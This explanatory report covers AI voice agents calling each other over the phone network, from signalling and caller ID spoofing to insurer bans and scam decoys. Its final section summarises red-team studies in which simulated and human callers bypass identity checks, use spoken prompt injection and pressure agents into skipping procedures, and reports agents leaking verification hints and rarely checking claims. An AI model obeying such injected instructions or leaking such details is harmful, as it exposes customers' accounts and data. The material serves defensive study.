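# Automated callers and AI voice agents facing each other on the phone network

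## What happens when a machine calls and a machine answers?

A voice agent is software that uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to hold spoken conversations. It can also act through connected tools, such as an appointment book or a customer database. Companies use voice agents to answer and place calls. A call between two voice agents is an agent-to-agent call.

Automated calling is much older than AI voice agents. The US telephone regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, defines a robocall as any call that comes from an automatic dialler or carries a recorded or artificial voice. Many robocalls are lawful and some are welcome, such as a notice that a school has closed, but many others are fraudulent. *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 2.56 billion robocalls a month in the United States in 2025, the highest since 2019,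 and $1.1 billion in reported losses to phone fraud that year.

A voice agent's outgoing call is also a robocall under the Commission's definition, because its voice is artificial. But a classic robocall plays its recording whatever the other party says, while a voice agent composes a response to what they say and may look up or change a record as a result. The other party can therefore influence what the agent does, in helpful or harmful ways.

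In an invented example, a clinic's voice agent phones a health insurer to ask whether a patient's insurance covers a scan, and the insurer's voice agent answers. Each agent acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. Here the principals are the clinic and the insurer.

### Dialling

For most of the telephone's history, the clinic's call would have gone over the public switched telephone network, where carriers connect the two parties with a circuit that stays open for the length of the call. Carriers set up and end these calls with Signalling System No. 7 (SS7), a protocol from the 1970s and 1980s that is still in use. Internet calling, or voice over IP, sends the voice as data packets instead and usually starts the call with the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP).

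*SIP* (Rosenberg, 2002) describes one call message by message, and the clinic's call would follow the same steps. The clinic's calling software sends an INVITE, a short text message with labelled fields for the call's identifier, the destination, the caller's address and the audio the software can handle. A server at the clinic's phone provider replies "Trying" and forwards the INVITE towards the insurer. The insurer's system returns "Ringing" and then, when it picks up, "OK" with its own audio settings. The clinic's software acknowledges this, and sound starts to flow both ways, generally by a different route from the set-up messages. Whichever side hangs up first sends a BYE.

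The caller's own software fills in the From field, which holds the caller's address. Altwlkany and colleagues note that neither SIP nor SS7 has a built-in check that the caller has a right to the number.

Phone carriers once had good reason to trust each other to report the caller accurately. *Secure Telephone Identity Problem Statement and Requirements* (Peterson, Schulzrinne and Tschofenig, 2014) describes an old network with a limited number of carriers, where the authorities could easily identify and punish one that misbehaved. Internet calling ended those conditions. A company that was never a traditional carrier can now act as a voice provider, possibly from outside the country whose numbers it uses, and the same company may be a customer on one call and a provider on the next.

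Caller ID spoofing means displaying a calling number that the caller has no right to use. Peterson and colleagues distinguish spoofers who impersonate a particular party, such as a bank or one of its customers, from those who want anonymity and switch rapidly between numbers so that they are hard to trace or block. Impersonation could give a caller direct access to someone's voicemail, because some systems played stored messages without a password if the call displayed the mailbox owner's number.

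A ban on every substituted number would also block honest callers, because a mismatch between the number displayed and the equipment placing the call proves very little. A doctor who rings a patient from a mobile phone wants the office number to appear, and a call centre displays the number of the company it works for. The clinic's agent may run in a software vendor's data centre, but the insurer should still see the clinic's number.

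Call details can also be lost on the route between the two companies. Adei, Madathil and colleagues (2025) report in *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* that the US has more than 7,300 providers, and that some links between them use SIP while others use SS7. Each provider chooses the next one by cost, reliability or its own policy. At the boundary, it typically ends the call and starts a new one on the far side so that it can apply its own routing and billing rules. The insurer receives the last provider's version of the set-up message, which can lack details from the first version, including the cryptographic signature that some countries now require providers to attach to the calling number.

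### Picking up

The insurer's agent is answering what this report calls an open channel, a line that anyone can call and where the answering side must respond before it knows who is calling. A published phone number has no equivalent of a website's login page, so callers have to identify themselves during the conversation. Until some check succeeds, the displayed number, the clinic's name and the patient's date of birth are only claims.

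The clinic's agent has a similar problem in reverse. *Multilingual Voicemail and Answering Machine Detection via Pretrained Audio Embeddings* (Altwlkany and Paric, 2026) explains that SIP and SS7 do not indicate whether a person or a machine picked up. Calling systems have to guess from the first seconds of sound, typically between one and five. In this line of work, "machine" covers both voicemail and automated phone menus (interactive voice response, or IVR), which route callers by keypress or speech.

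An early rule of thumb, still found in the open-source phone system Asterisk, treats a short reply as a human and a long greeting as voicemail. Newer detectors do better. Altwlkany and Paric compared seven detectors on a private set of recordings. The most accurate one transcribed the greeting and had a large language model classify the text, and it was right 91% of the time. None of these methods was designed for a machine that converses. If the insurer's AI agent answers with a brief hello and a pause, Asterisk's rule would label it a person.

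### What the line does to the voice

Both agents produce clean synthetic speech, but the phone line removes much of the sound. The standard telephone codec, or method of encoding sound, is G.711, which measures the sound 8,000 times per second and compresses each measurement from 16 bits to 8 on a logarithmic scale. The line carries only frequencies between 300 and 3,400 Hz. Much of the difference between an "s" and an "f" is above that range, which is one reason people spell their names over the phone.

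Software can convert the sound back to a higher rate before recognition, but this does not restore the lost frequencies. The effect on accuracy varies a lot. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) passed recordings of real speakers through telephone codecs and averaged the error rates of seven recognisers. G.711 raised the share of wrong words from 4.1% to 10.4% in English read aloud, while in conversational English it rose only from 19.9% to 20.5%. GSM, the codec of older mobile phones, raised the share of wrong characters in conversational Korean from 19.5% to 47.6%.

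Damaged sound can also cause a recogniser to add words that nobody spoke. Tay and colleagues cut recordings off in mid-sentence or mid-word, as happens when the network lags or an agent stops listening too soon, and found that recognisers often added a plausible continuation. They give the example of "delete" becoming "delete all". A voice agent may act on the extra word before a person reading the transcript could question it.

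When a person calls, the phone can also pick up other people talking in the room. In *The Voice on the Line*, Zolkepli (2026) ran a speech recogniser on 265 recordings with a second voice nearby. It got 23% of the words wrong, almost all of them because it had transcribed the other person. Ordinary noise suppression does not help, since the unwanted sound is speech. The clinic's agent has no microphone to pick up background voices, so this problem should mostly disappear when software calls. The insurer's agent must still be able to handle background speech, because the next caller may be a person in a busy waiting room.

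### One turn of speech

Suppose the clinic's agent has read out a member number and asked about the scan. Many voice agents would handle that question with a chain of separate programs, often called a cascade. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) timed two such chains, built with the open-source frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit, in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*. Their agents negotiated freight rates in Spanish. A program played recorded lines to the agents in telephone format, without using a phone network, and measured the wait as a listener would experience it over 77 calls per system.

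The chain begins with a detector that determines whether the other side has finished speaking. The agent interrupts the caller if the detector responds too early and leaves a silence if it responds too late. LiveKit's detector usually took about 0.6 seconds, but in 31% of responses it predicted that the speaker would continue and waited for its maximum of 2.5 seconds.

Speech recognition starts turning the sound into text before the detector has produced a result, and the final transcript was ready about 0.23 seconds after the speech ended. The language model then receives its operator's instructions, the conversation so far and the new transcript as a single text. It took roughly 0.7 seconds to begin a reply.

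To answer the clinic's question, the model needs a tool call. It writes a structured request, and ordinary program code carries it out (here, by searching the insurer's policy records) and adds the result to the model's text. In the freight test, a tool call added about a second of delay. The designers of that test also stored the maximum price, 21,000 pesos, in a tool instead of in the model's instructions. The tool checked each price before the agent offered it and returned "accepted" or "rejected", so the model could not simply read the maximum out to a carrier who asked.

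Speech synthesis, the last step, turns the reply into sound. The median wait from the end of the carrier's line to the start of a real answer was 2.6 seconds with Pipecat and 3.1 seconds with LiveKit. Between people, the most common gap is under 0.2 seconds. If both machines in the clinic's call were as slow as Pipecat, ten questions and ten answers would include about 52 seconds of silence.

Misheard numbers are a worse problem than slowness, which is tolerable on a call about insurance, and the usual accuracy figures hide them. In the freight test, the cascades got 5 to 6% of all words wrong but about 13% of the sums of money. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness with names and codes in simulated calls to airlines, health-care personnel departments and IT desks. One wrong character makes a confirmation code useless but barely affects the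 word error rate. Across seven cascades in the study, the share of such details transcribed correctly correlated very closely with the share of tasks completed (0.93).

Longer codes are more likely to be misheard. If each character is heard correctly with probability p and errors are independent, a code of n characters comes through intact with probability pⁿ. At 98% per character, a ten-character member number comes through intact only about 82% of the time.

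### Models that take in and produce speech directly

The alternative to a cascade is a speech-to-speech model, which takes in sound and produces sound without a separate recogniser or synthesiser. In hybrid systems, a model takes in audio directly but produces a written reply, which a separate synthesiser turns into speech. Some speech-to-speech models can process incoming sound while they produce speech.

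Popoca Moran and colleagues tested one of these, OpenAI's GPT-Live, on the same freight calls. It got 2.9% of the amounts wrong, far fewer than the cascades, although this figure comes from the transcript that the service returns with the audio. The listener waited 2.4 seconds for an answer, hardly less than with the cascades. GPT-Live began to answer after 0.8 seconds by its own timestamps, and the rest of the wait was mostly the time the sound took to travel to OpenAI's service and back.

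Bogavelli and colleagues found a clearer gap in the timing of replies, where three speech-to-speech models scored 0.82 to 0.83 out of 1 and the cascades scored 0.28 to 0.58. The three cascades that were best at their tasks averaged more than five seconds on turns with a tool call. But the share of conversations that broke the operator's policies was about 25 percentage points higher for the speech-to-speech models. This comparison slightly favors the cascades, because more of their calls stalled halfway, and a stalled call offers fewer chances to break a rule.

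In a cascade, the language model works from the transcript itself, so the operator can log or filter the model's exact input before the model receives it. An operator that chooses a single speech-to-speech model loses access to this intermediate stage. That model's transcript is a by-product and may differ from how the model interpreted the sound.

None of these designs is yet as dependable on the phone as a language model is in writing. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested speech-to-speech models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, released between December 2025 and February 2026, on 278 customer-service tasks. A text-only model, GPT-5, completed 85% of the tasks. The voice models completed 31 to 51% over clear telephone-quality sound, and 26 to 38% when the simulated callers had varied accents, spoke over background noise and often interrupted. In a typical failure, the model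 misheard a name and the identity check then failed. OpenAI's newer GPT-Live was not in that test, so the gap may have narrowed since. A call from the clinic's agent to the insurer would at least be free of background noise and coughing from the caller.

### Facts, requests and attacks in one channel

The clinic's agent might give the patient's member number, ask a question about the scan, and then say something worded to sound like an instruction from the insurer. The insurer's agent receives all three as the same kind of sound, and they enter the same text or audio stream as everything else the model works from.

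Telephone engineers have met this problem before. In the 1960s, callers could phone for free by playing a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone, because the network carried its own commands on the same channel as the voices. John Draper found that a toy whistle from a cereal box made the right note. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) credits the eventual fix to SS7, which from the 1980s carried commands on a separate channel that callers' tones could not reach. Rosenberg's separation of call set-up from audio has a precedent in SS7.

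A language model puts instructions and data back together. Schneier argues that this is hard to undo, because a model's usefulness depends on its input changing what it does. The resulting weakness is prompt injection, in which a model follows input as an instruction when it should treat it as information. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, likewise says that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data inside a prompt. Developers can train models to resist known attacks and filter their input, but Schneier expects such defences to stay piecemeal. Alongside them, he includes limits on who can reach the model and what it can do.

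The first of those limits is mostly unavailable on an open channel, because the insurer wants strangers to be able to call. The clinic's agent is also exposed. Although it chose whom to dial, it has to take in whatever the answering side says, and it may hold a patient's records during the call.

Stray speech can have consequences even without an attacker. In a separate set of freight calls, Popoca Moran and colleagues had the simulated carrier murmur short acknowledgements while the agent was still talking. An "ok" led to a registered agreement in 3 of 15 calls with Pipecat, 2 of 15 with LiveKit, and none with GPT-Live. These counts are small and come from default settings. If the insurer's agent made the same mistake with the clinic's "ok", the BYE message would end the call but leave the wrong entry in the insurer's records.

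## Which automated systems already meet on the phone?

Several companies sell voice agents that phone US health insurers for clinics, and some insurers have put chatbots on their own phone lines. There seems to be no public count of calls between two machines, and the published figures each cover only one end of the call.

The largest figure describes callers. *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026), from YouMail, which sells protection against such calls, reports a total that works out at about 1,640 robocalls a second. *YouMail launches National Spam Reporting Center* (Daut, 2026) attributes nearly half of US robocalls to scams and telemarketing. This may explain why Altwlkany and colleagues cite a much lower monthly average for 2025, 2.56 billion, which probably leaves out reminders, alerts and other calls that people want.

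Machines have met on the phone in a weak sense for decades, whenever a recorded message reached voicemail. Robocall totals combine recordings with voice agents and don't show whether a person or a machine answered. Counting the calls in which each machine responds to the other would require information from both ends. A vendor knows its own agent placed a call, and a phone company knows its own screener answered one, but each has to guess from the sound what is at the other end.

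### Robocalls and call screeners

A call screener answers on the owner's behalf and asks the caller to explain the call. AT&T's chief data officer described one, a "digital receptionist," in September 2025, when the company was testing it with selected customers. *Tired of Screening Spam Calls?* (Markus, 2025) explains that the receptionist runs inside the phone network, so customers don't need an app and it still answers when their phone is out of range.

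The receptionist asks who is calling and why, and uses language models to process the reply. It then assesses whether the caller is human, how urgent the call is and whether it meets the customer's criteria. If the call passes, the receptionist puts it through and leaves the line. It can also handle simple tasks itself, such as taking a message or accepting a delivery window. If callers won't identify themselves, have the wrong number or don't meet the criteria, it takes a message or hangs up. It also hangs up when it recognises a pattern of fraud. The customer can follow a live transcript and pick up at any point. Numbers on a "Do Not Screen" list, such as those of family or a doctor, ring straight through.

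Google's Call Screen, a feature of its Pixel phones, also asks who is calling and why, and shows the owner a transcript. In its automatic mode, it hangs up on calls it classifies as robocalls or spam and rings the phone for the others. Apple added a simpler screener to the iPhone in 2025. A synthetic voice asks callers from unsaved numbers for their name and reason, and after they reply, the phone rings and shows the reply as text. Unlike AT&T's receptionist, Apple's screener leaves the owner to decide whether to answer, so it is closer to an answering machine than to a voice agent.

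Screeners work well against classic robocalls because a recording can't answer their questions, but a voice agent can. If the clinic's agent phoned a patient to move an appointment, it could immediately give the clinic's name and the reason for the call, which would be enough to make an iPhone ring. AT&T's receptionist might still turn the call away, because one of the things it checks is whether the caller is human. Markus doesn't explain what happens to automated callers with a legitimate reason to call. A fraudster's voice agent could give the same answers as the clinic's, so a plausible reply is weaker evidence that a call is legitimate than it was when most automated callers could only play a recording.

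If the exemption list relies on the displayed number alone, a caller who spoofs the doctor's number would never hear the questions.

Screeners will probably answer more calls as more people switch them on. WBAP's *Illegal Robocalls Still Hit Billions A Year* (2026) reported in September that the Federal Communications Commission has published free guides to the blocking tools on iPhones and Android phones and at AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon. It is unclear how many robocalls already reach a screener. Markus says AT&T blocks or labels more than 2 billion robocalls a month, but doesn't say how many calls the receptionist has answered.

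### Voice agents that phone health insurers

The best-documented dispute over AI callers concerns US health insurance. Clinics have to ask insurers what a patient's plan covers and what has happened to a claim, and they still ask many of those questions by phone. Elion's *Payer-Facing AI Phone Calls* describes a category of products that make these calls ("payer" is the industry's word for an insurer). These products check eligibility and benefits, ask about prior authorization (the insurer's advance approval of a treatment), follow up on claims and appeal denials. They also handle credentialing, the checks a doctor goes through before joining an insurer's network. Some vendors keep human staff ready to take over when the software gets stuck. One vendor, Infinitus, says it has made more than 7 million automated calls.

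Some insurers don't want these calls. On 28 April 2026, the New York insurer Fidelis Care told clinics that it was "unable to accept calls" from AI or other automated systems for any purpose, including claim status and payment details (Fidelis Care, 2026). It posted the notice again on 1 July. It had used almost identical words in July 2024 (Fidelis Care, 2024) and October 2025 (Fidelis Care, 2025), so the 2026 notices don't show a new backlash, but the repetition suggests that the calls kept coming.

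Fidelis Care's stated reason is that its representatives may verify protected health information only with a live person, to comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. HIPAA requires an insurer to check who is asking for a patient's information and whether they are entitled to it, but it doesn't generally require the person asking to be a human on the phone. Fidelis Care itself sends clinics to its web portal, where software answers. The live-person rule therefore looks like the insurer's own way of meeting the law. It makes some sense, because callers to an open phone line don't have to log in as portal users do.

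Molina Healthcare of California has the strictest rule. Its bulletin *Immediate Compliance Required* (2026), dated 11 May, prohibits clinics in its network from using AI voice bots, cloned voices or any synthetic or automated speech to call the company. The ban covers billing, claims, eligibility, prior authorization and every other administrative purpose. A clinic that uses such a system, directly or through a vendor, breaches its contract and must stop immediately and set up controls to prevent further use. The bulletin cites contractual and regulatory requirements but doesn't explain what harm the calls do.

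Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Kansas set conditions on AI calls instead of banning them. Its notice, *Information regarding Artificial Intelligence (AI) calls*, reports an "influx" of AI calls checking whether patients are covered. The notice is undated, but the insurer listed it in a newsletter that appears to be from 2023, so it is evidence of an early wave of calls, before most of today's voice models existed.

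The Kansas insurer warned clinics that AI calls would count against a payment incentive for using electronic self-service. It also asks clinics to name their business partners and supply a copy of the agreement with each AI vendor, which HIPAA requires of any company that handles patient data for a clinic. The insurer's staff can then check that the vendor a caller names works for that clinic, but they can't tell from the paperwork whether the caller belongs to the vendor. Another version of the notice from Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Kansas leaves out any mention of the influx or the incentive but keeps the request for names.

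Two vendors have responded to the refusals in undated blog posts. Both sell such calls, so they have an interest in how clinics see the dispute. Infinitus sympathises with the insurers. It says a thin layer of software over a general-purpose language model can't handle a benefits call properly, so the calls run long, and dozens of such agents tie up an insurer's lines and delay everyone else. SuperDial's *Why Are Insurance Payors Starting to Reject AI Agent Calls?* gives much the same explanation and adds that weak agents get lost in phone menus and misread the rules on claims.

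Both vendors say insurers accept their calls. The vendors call from stable numbers that insurers can recognise, tell insurers in advance how many calls to expect, and collect whatever information they can electronically before dialling. Infinitus adds that most of the larger insurers have set up dedicated lines or call centres for its agents, some with specially trained staff. Each vendor also says its technology has shortened some benefit-verification calls by about a third.

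These claims are hard to check because neither vendor names the insurers behind the shorter calls or publishes the rate at which insurers refuse its agents. Infinitus writes that insurers aren't blocking its calls, but then qualifies this by saying that it is refused less often than other vendors and that there are "limited exceptions". Molina's ban has no exemption for well-made agents, so as written it applies to both companies.

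The vendors' answer also doesn't address the objection from two of the three insurers. Fidelis Care and Molina object to machine callers as such, and neither mentions slow or clumsy calls, so shorter calls wouldn't satisfy them. The Kansas insurer's worry about volume is closer to the vendors' account, and vendors can meet its request for names. Both sides may still be describing their own experience accurately, since an insurer with a dedicated line for a known vendor is in a different position from one whose staff answer a call from an unfamiliar machine and must decide whether to discuss a patient with it.

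A recognisable number helps with routing, but it is weak proof of identity because callers can spoof it. The bans are hard to enforce because staff first have to notice that the caller is a machine. An agent that announces itself is therefore the easiest to refuse.

Most of these calls probably have a voice agent at only one end. Fidelis Care's policy covers what its human representatives may do. SuperDial writes that its agent dials only when it needs "direct human confirmation", and Infinitus mentions trained staff on the insurers' side. The vendor's agent first navigates the insurer's automated phone menu, then usually talks to an employee.

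That could change as insurers automate their side. Becker's *Health plan customer service reps have AI in their ear* reports that an AI chatbot at UnitedHealth Group was the first to respond to more than 65 million customer calls in 2024. The lines that clinics use may work differently. If insurers put similar software on those lines, calls like the invented one could become common without either company planning for them.

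### Customers and suppliers that send an agent

Fewer cases are documented outside health care. In 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that phones restaurants and hair salons to make bookings. Markus expects a future AT&T agent to do something similar, either connecting the customer to a restaurant or making the reservation itself. If the agent called a restaurant that used an AI receptionist, two automated systems would be handling an ordinary commercial call.

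Suppliers have the same incentive. In the freight-rate test by Popoca Moran and colleagues, a set of recorded lines stood in for the carrier, but a real carrier could use its own agent. Fraudsters also use machines to call companies, including bots that probe phone menus for account information.

None of this gives a usable figure for how often customers' or suppliers' agents reach an automated company line. The companies at either end would know only their own share of these calls, and they have little reason to publish it.

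### Scam callers and decoys

In the third pairing, the system that answers the call pretends to be a victim. Apate, an Australian company that grew out of research at Macquarie University, runs AI agents that pose as ordinary people and keep scammers talking. Lacsina recounts in *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time* that Apate's founder, Dali Kaafar, had the idea after keeping a scammer on the phone for 44 minutes during a family picnic.

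Apate's bots have different ages, accents and personalities. Antipov (2026) reports in the Russian article *Цифровой лохотрон наоборот* that there are about 350,000 of them, and that some answer immediately while others put the caller off until later. Besides using up callers' time, the bots get them to reveal bank accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and fraudulent web addresses, which Apate passes on to banks and phone companies.

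In *“假扮受害者”“以骗制骗”*, a Chinese profile of Apate, 张 explains that calls reach the company's bots in two ways. A phone company can divert calls that it considers high-risk, or Apate can place decoy numbers on the network and wait for scammers to dial them. When a call is diverted, the customer's phone never rings and the scammer believes that the customer has answered.

The fullest public account of diversion is *Apate.ai use case* (2025), from the mobile operators' trade association, GSMA. It covers a pilot at TPG Telecom, which runs the Vodafone brand in Australia. TPG diverted more than 280,000 calls, which used up over 100 days of scammers' time. The longest call lasted 54 minutes. Niesche (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives a later count for Vodafone of more than 435,000 calls and seven months of scammers' time. Lacsina reports that the TPG total was nearly 590,000 calls by October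 2026. Across all its clients, Apate counted 2.5 million conversations and 17 years of scammers' time.

Dividing the time by the number of conversations gives a less dramatic picture.

| Source | What it counts | Time used up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSMA, October 2025 | 280,000 calls at TPG | 100 days | 31 seconds |
| Niesche, December 2025 | 435,000 calls at Vodafone | 7 months | 42 seconds |
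| Lacsina, October 2026 | 2.5 million calls and messages, all clients | 17 years | 3.6 minutes |

These averages assume 24-hour days. If Apate and TPG meant eight-hour working days, the averages would be a third as long. Either way, the typical diverted call is very short, and a few long ones account for much of the total time. One 54-minute call lasts as long as about 100 average calls in the pilot. Antipov reports that some calls have lasted more than two hours. The early bots did better, averaging five minutes a call, and their developers were aiming for 40, according to Macquarie University's *Scamming the scammers* (2023). The university's bots may have received more promising calls than a phone company's filter does.

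The 17 years are harder to interpret because they include text messages. If TPG's 590,000 calls continued to last 42 seconds on average, they would make up almost a quarter of Apate's conversations but only about a twentieth of the time. The other 1.9 million conversations would average around four and a half minutes each. Lacsina doesn't explain how the time was counted, and the total for a text exchange depends on whether it includes the waits between messages.

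The figures also don't show whether the callers were people. Some certainly were. Apate reports that scammers get frustrated and swear at its bots, and Niesche describes a caller who spent seven and a half minutes explaining a fake charge for a laptop. An average of 31 seconds would fit people who hang up once they suspect something, but it would fit equally well with automatic diallers that drop the line and recordings that play to the end. The published totals don't separate these cases, so Apate's 2.5 million conversations can't be used as a count of machines talking to machines.

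A decoy's value depends partly on whether the scam caller is a person. A person who spends ten minutes with a bot can't spend those minutes on a real victim. A voice agent can handle many calls at once, so keeping it talking costs the scammer little more than computing and phone charges. The information the decoy collects would still be useful, since even in an automated scam the caller has to tell the victim where to send the money.

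Evidence that decoys reduce losses is weak so far. Using a method from Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre, GSMA estimates that the pilot prevented more than $7.6 million in losses, or about $27 per diverted call. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, another of Apate's clients, reported a 76% fall in customers' scam losses from their peak, but 张 points out that the bank introduced several other protections over the same period, so Apate can't take sole credit. Decoys also handle only a small part of the traffic. Niesche reports that Vodafone had blocked 37 million fraudulent calls outright in 2025, about 85 for every call it diverted.

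Diversion can also catch honest callers. GSMA reports 98% accuracy for scam detection but doesn't define accuracy. If it means that 98% of the 280,000 diverted calls were scams, about 5,600 were not. The pilot had an escape process that restored such calls in under 20 seconds. A person who hears a stranger's voice will usually notice that something is wrong. But the clinic's agent, calling about an appointment, might mistake the decoy for the patient and begin to discuss the visit with software designed to draw out details.

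Other phone companies may soon have decoys. Mobileum, which supplies software to phone companies, is offering operators a package that combines its detection system with Apate's bots, according to a September 2026 release on Business Wire. In Russia, the mobile operator T2 wants a system that can hold at least 250 scammers on the line at once, as reported in CNews' *Т2 запустит мощный ИИ, чтобы изводить телефонных мошенников* (2026). T2's fraud filter would choose the calls, and an AI agent would pose as the subscriber for as long as possible without revealing personal information or codes from text messages. T2 is still collecting information from possible suppliers, with a deadline of 11 December 2026.

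## What can a hostile caller get from a voice agent by talking to it?

A caller who fools a scam decoy gets little, because the details it gives out are false. A company's voice agent has access to real customer records and can often change them, and a fraudster can call it as easily as a customer can. Many attacks need only ordinary speech. The caller can give a false identity, apply pressure, phrase an instruction as if it came from the company, or just keep the agent talking.

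The most detailed published test of such attacks is *Aegis* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026). The researchers built simulated voice agents for a bank, an IT support desk and a logistics company. Each had a database and tools for jobs such as transferring money, resetting a password or changing a delivery address. The agents had to verify callers before serving them, and the bank's agent did this by asking for a phone number and the answer to a security question.

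The agents ran on seven models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba. The caller was GPT-4o, speaking through a synthetic voice. In each conversation it had one of five goals and played one of five characters, such as an impatient customer or someone claiming to be an employee. It adapted what it said to the agent's replies and had ten exchanges to succeed. It tried each combination of goal and character ten times, for a total of 250 conversations per model. GPT-4o also read the transcripts and judged which attacks had worked.

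### Getting past the identity check

Li and colleagues connected the agents to their databases in two ways. With direct access, the model could read customers' records and compare them with what the caller said. With query-only access, it had to send each request to an intermediary program, which returned results without showing the records. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates (the share of attempts that reached the attacker's goal) among the seven models.

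| Attack goal | What the caller gets | Direct access | Query-only access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication bypass | Account information or actions without passing the identity check | 9.2–18.0% | 0% |
| Privacy leakage | Personal or internal data | 13.6–27.8% | 0% |
| Privilege escalation | More access, or a higher limit, than policy allows | 6.4–27.8% | 3.2–14.8% |
| Data poisoning | The agent's acceptance of false information or instructions | 3.6–18.8% | 7.2–15.2% |
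| Resource abuse | Answers that have nothing to do with the agent's job | 36.8–71.8% | 44.8–71.2% |

Query-only access stopped every attempt to bypass the identity check or extract private data. (The paper's text puts the highest bypass rate with direct access at 20.8%, but its tables list that figure for a rerun in which another model, Grok-4.1, did the attacking.)

With direct access, the model sees both the stored security answer and the caller's words, and decides whether they match. A plausible excuse can affect that decision, and the model can also reveal private parts of a record. With query-only access, ordinary code compares the caller's answer with the stored one. Excuses and claims of authority make no difference because the code doesn't receive them, and the model can't reveal a record it hasn't seen. A fraudster who phoned the insurer posing as the clinic might convince the insurer's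 agent and still not get the patient's file.

All seven models had zero successes in 50 attempts, so the finding is fairly strong for this attacker, although one such result alone would be consistent with a true rate of several per cent. The other percentages are less certain. Fifty attempts can't produce a rate of 27.8%, so the researchers must have averaged their results in some way that the paper doesn't describe. The judge's rule for privacy leakage also makes no exception for the caller's own details, so some of the "leaks" may have been harmless.

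Tests with a synthetic caller may understate the danger of direct access. When three people made the calls instead, they bypassed the check in 13.6 to 22.0% of attempts. On every model, their success rate was three to five percentage points higher than the software's. Li and colleagues didn't repeat this small trial with query-only access.

The models in *Aegis* are also old, the newest being Gemini 2.5. More recent agents seem better at rejecting false identities, but they still help impostors in another way. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven versions of a simulated bank's card service, built from voice products available in July 2026, with a total of 3,300 calls from simulated customers. The agents could look up a customer's record to check the caller's answers, much as in the direct-access design, and were instructed to reveal nothing until the answers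 matched. They passed all 33 calls in which the caller tried to avoid the check with a story about a branch manager, 32 of 33 with pressure from a supposed bank employee, and 29 of 33 in which the caller falsely claimed to have passed the check already.

The agents did much worse at concealing why a check had failed. They passed only 13 of 33 calls in which callers probed for which detail was wrong, and 11 of 33 in which callers failed the check repeatedly. Such hints let a caller correct one detail at a time. If a fraudster has ten possible values for each of two details, being told which detail is wrong after each attempt cuts the maximum number of attempts from 100 to at most 20.

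Meyer's team later moved the check into code. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen agents on a utility company's billing line, including newer models such as GPT-Live and Gemini 3.8 Live. A verification tool returned only whether the caller's details matched and how many attempts remained, and it locked after three failures. The other tools blocked access to an account until the caller passed the check, an arrangement called a verification gate. The agents kept to the restriction in 99.0% of the calls that the researchers could grade.

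That figure doesn't measure resistance to attack. The callers were ordinary customers, some of them angry, and a call in which nobody passed the check still counted as a success if the agent disclosed nothing and left the account alone. The check was also fairly loose, since it accepted names that only sounded alike. The tool never gave the model a hint to pass on, but it couldn't stop the model from making one up.

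Even a strict identity check proves only that the caller knows the right answers. The utility's agents asked for an account number, a name and one more detail, which could be the postal code or the amount of the last bill. Someone with a stolen bill would probably know all three.

### Pressure and spoken instructions

A verification gate doesn't stop a caller who can pass it. In the *Aegis* bank, the attacker started with valid login details for every goal except authentication bypass, as a dishonest customer would.

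With query-only access, privilege escalation still succeeded in up to 14.8% of attempts. For example, the bank's agent could request a higher credit limit for a customer, and the tool could approve the request automatically. Whether an attack succeeded therefore depended largely on whether the model passed on a request it should have refused. Code could probably have stopped more of these attacks. A bank could cap credit increases in the tool itself, as Popoca Moran and colleagues did with freight prices. It's harder to write code that decides whether an unusual request below the cap is reasonable.

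In data poisoning, the caller tries to get the agent to accept a false fact or rule that will affect what it does later. A caller who invents a rule and presents it as company policy is using spoken prompt injection. Query-only access gave no clear protection against data poisoning. The success rate rose slightly on five of the seven models and fell on the other two, both from Alibaba. The attack comes through what the caller says, which the agent has to process regardless of how it reads its database.

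The newer agents in the card-service test resisted spoken prompt injection well. Meyer and colleagues tested it in one scenario, and no agent broke the safety rule in the 32 calls they could grade. One scenario is limited evidence, though. The survey *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) cites work by Ivry and Watanabe in which harmful instructions got past a model's safeguards when the speaker placed them in the middle of an otherwise harmless conversation.

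Callers who pressed agents to skip a procedure succeeded far more often than callers who pressed them about identity. The bank's policy required agents to offer to freeze a lost or stolen card before replacing it. Agents followed this policy in 1 of 33 calls when callers demanded a replacement without the freeze, and in 13 of 33 when callers were merely impatient. Developers have probably trained their models hard to resist impostors and injected commands, but a request to skip a step sounds like it comes from an ordinary customer in a hurry. Code could help here too, by blocking the replacement tool until the agent has offered the freeze.

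There is little evidence on how the latest models handle a persistent liar on the phone. The closest test used text messages. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models the role of a personal assistant with access to its user's payment apps, messages and passwords. The attacker, GPT-5.4, posed as someone the user might trust, started with small requests and worked up to large ones. Unlike in *Aegis*, the researchers used the software's logs to judge success, so an attack counted only if money moved or sensitive information got out.

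On the Chinese-language tasks, the attack success rate ranged from 16.9% for GPT-6 to 84.3% for the small open model Qwen3-8B. When the attacker added prompt injection to its lies, the rate rose for eight of the eleven models. It rose from 16.9% to 42.5% for GPT-6 and from 18.1% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, but fell from 35.0% to 15.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Resistance to lies therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to injected commands, or vice versa.

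These rates are much worse than those for bank impostors in the card-service test, and the difference in set-up probably explains much of the gap. The assistants had broad powers over someone's money, and the researchers wanted to see what the models would do without outside safeguards. The attackers also knew things about the user, and in the hardest tasks, accomplices confirmed the false story when the assistant tried to check it. Most assistants rarely tried to check, and even the best model verified fewer than a third of the claims it could have checked with its tools.

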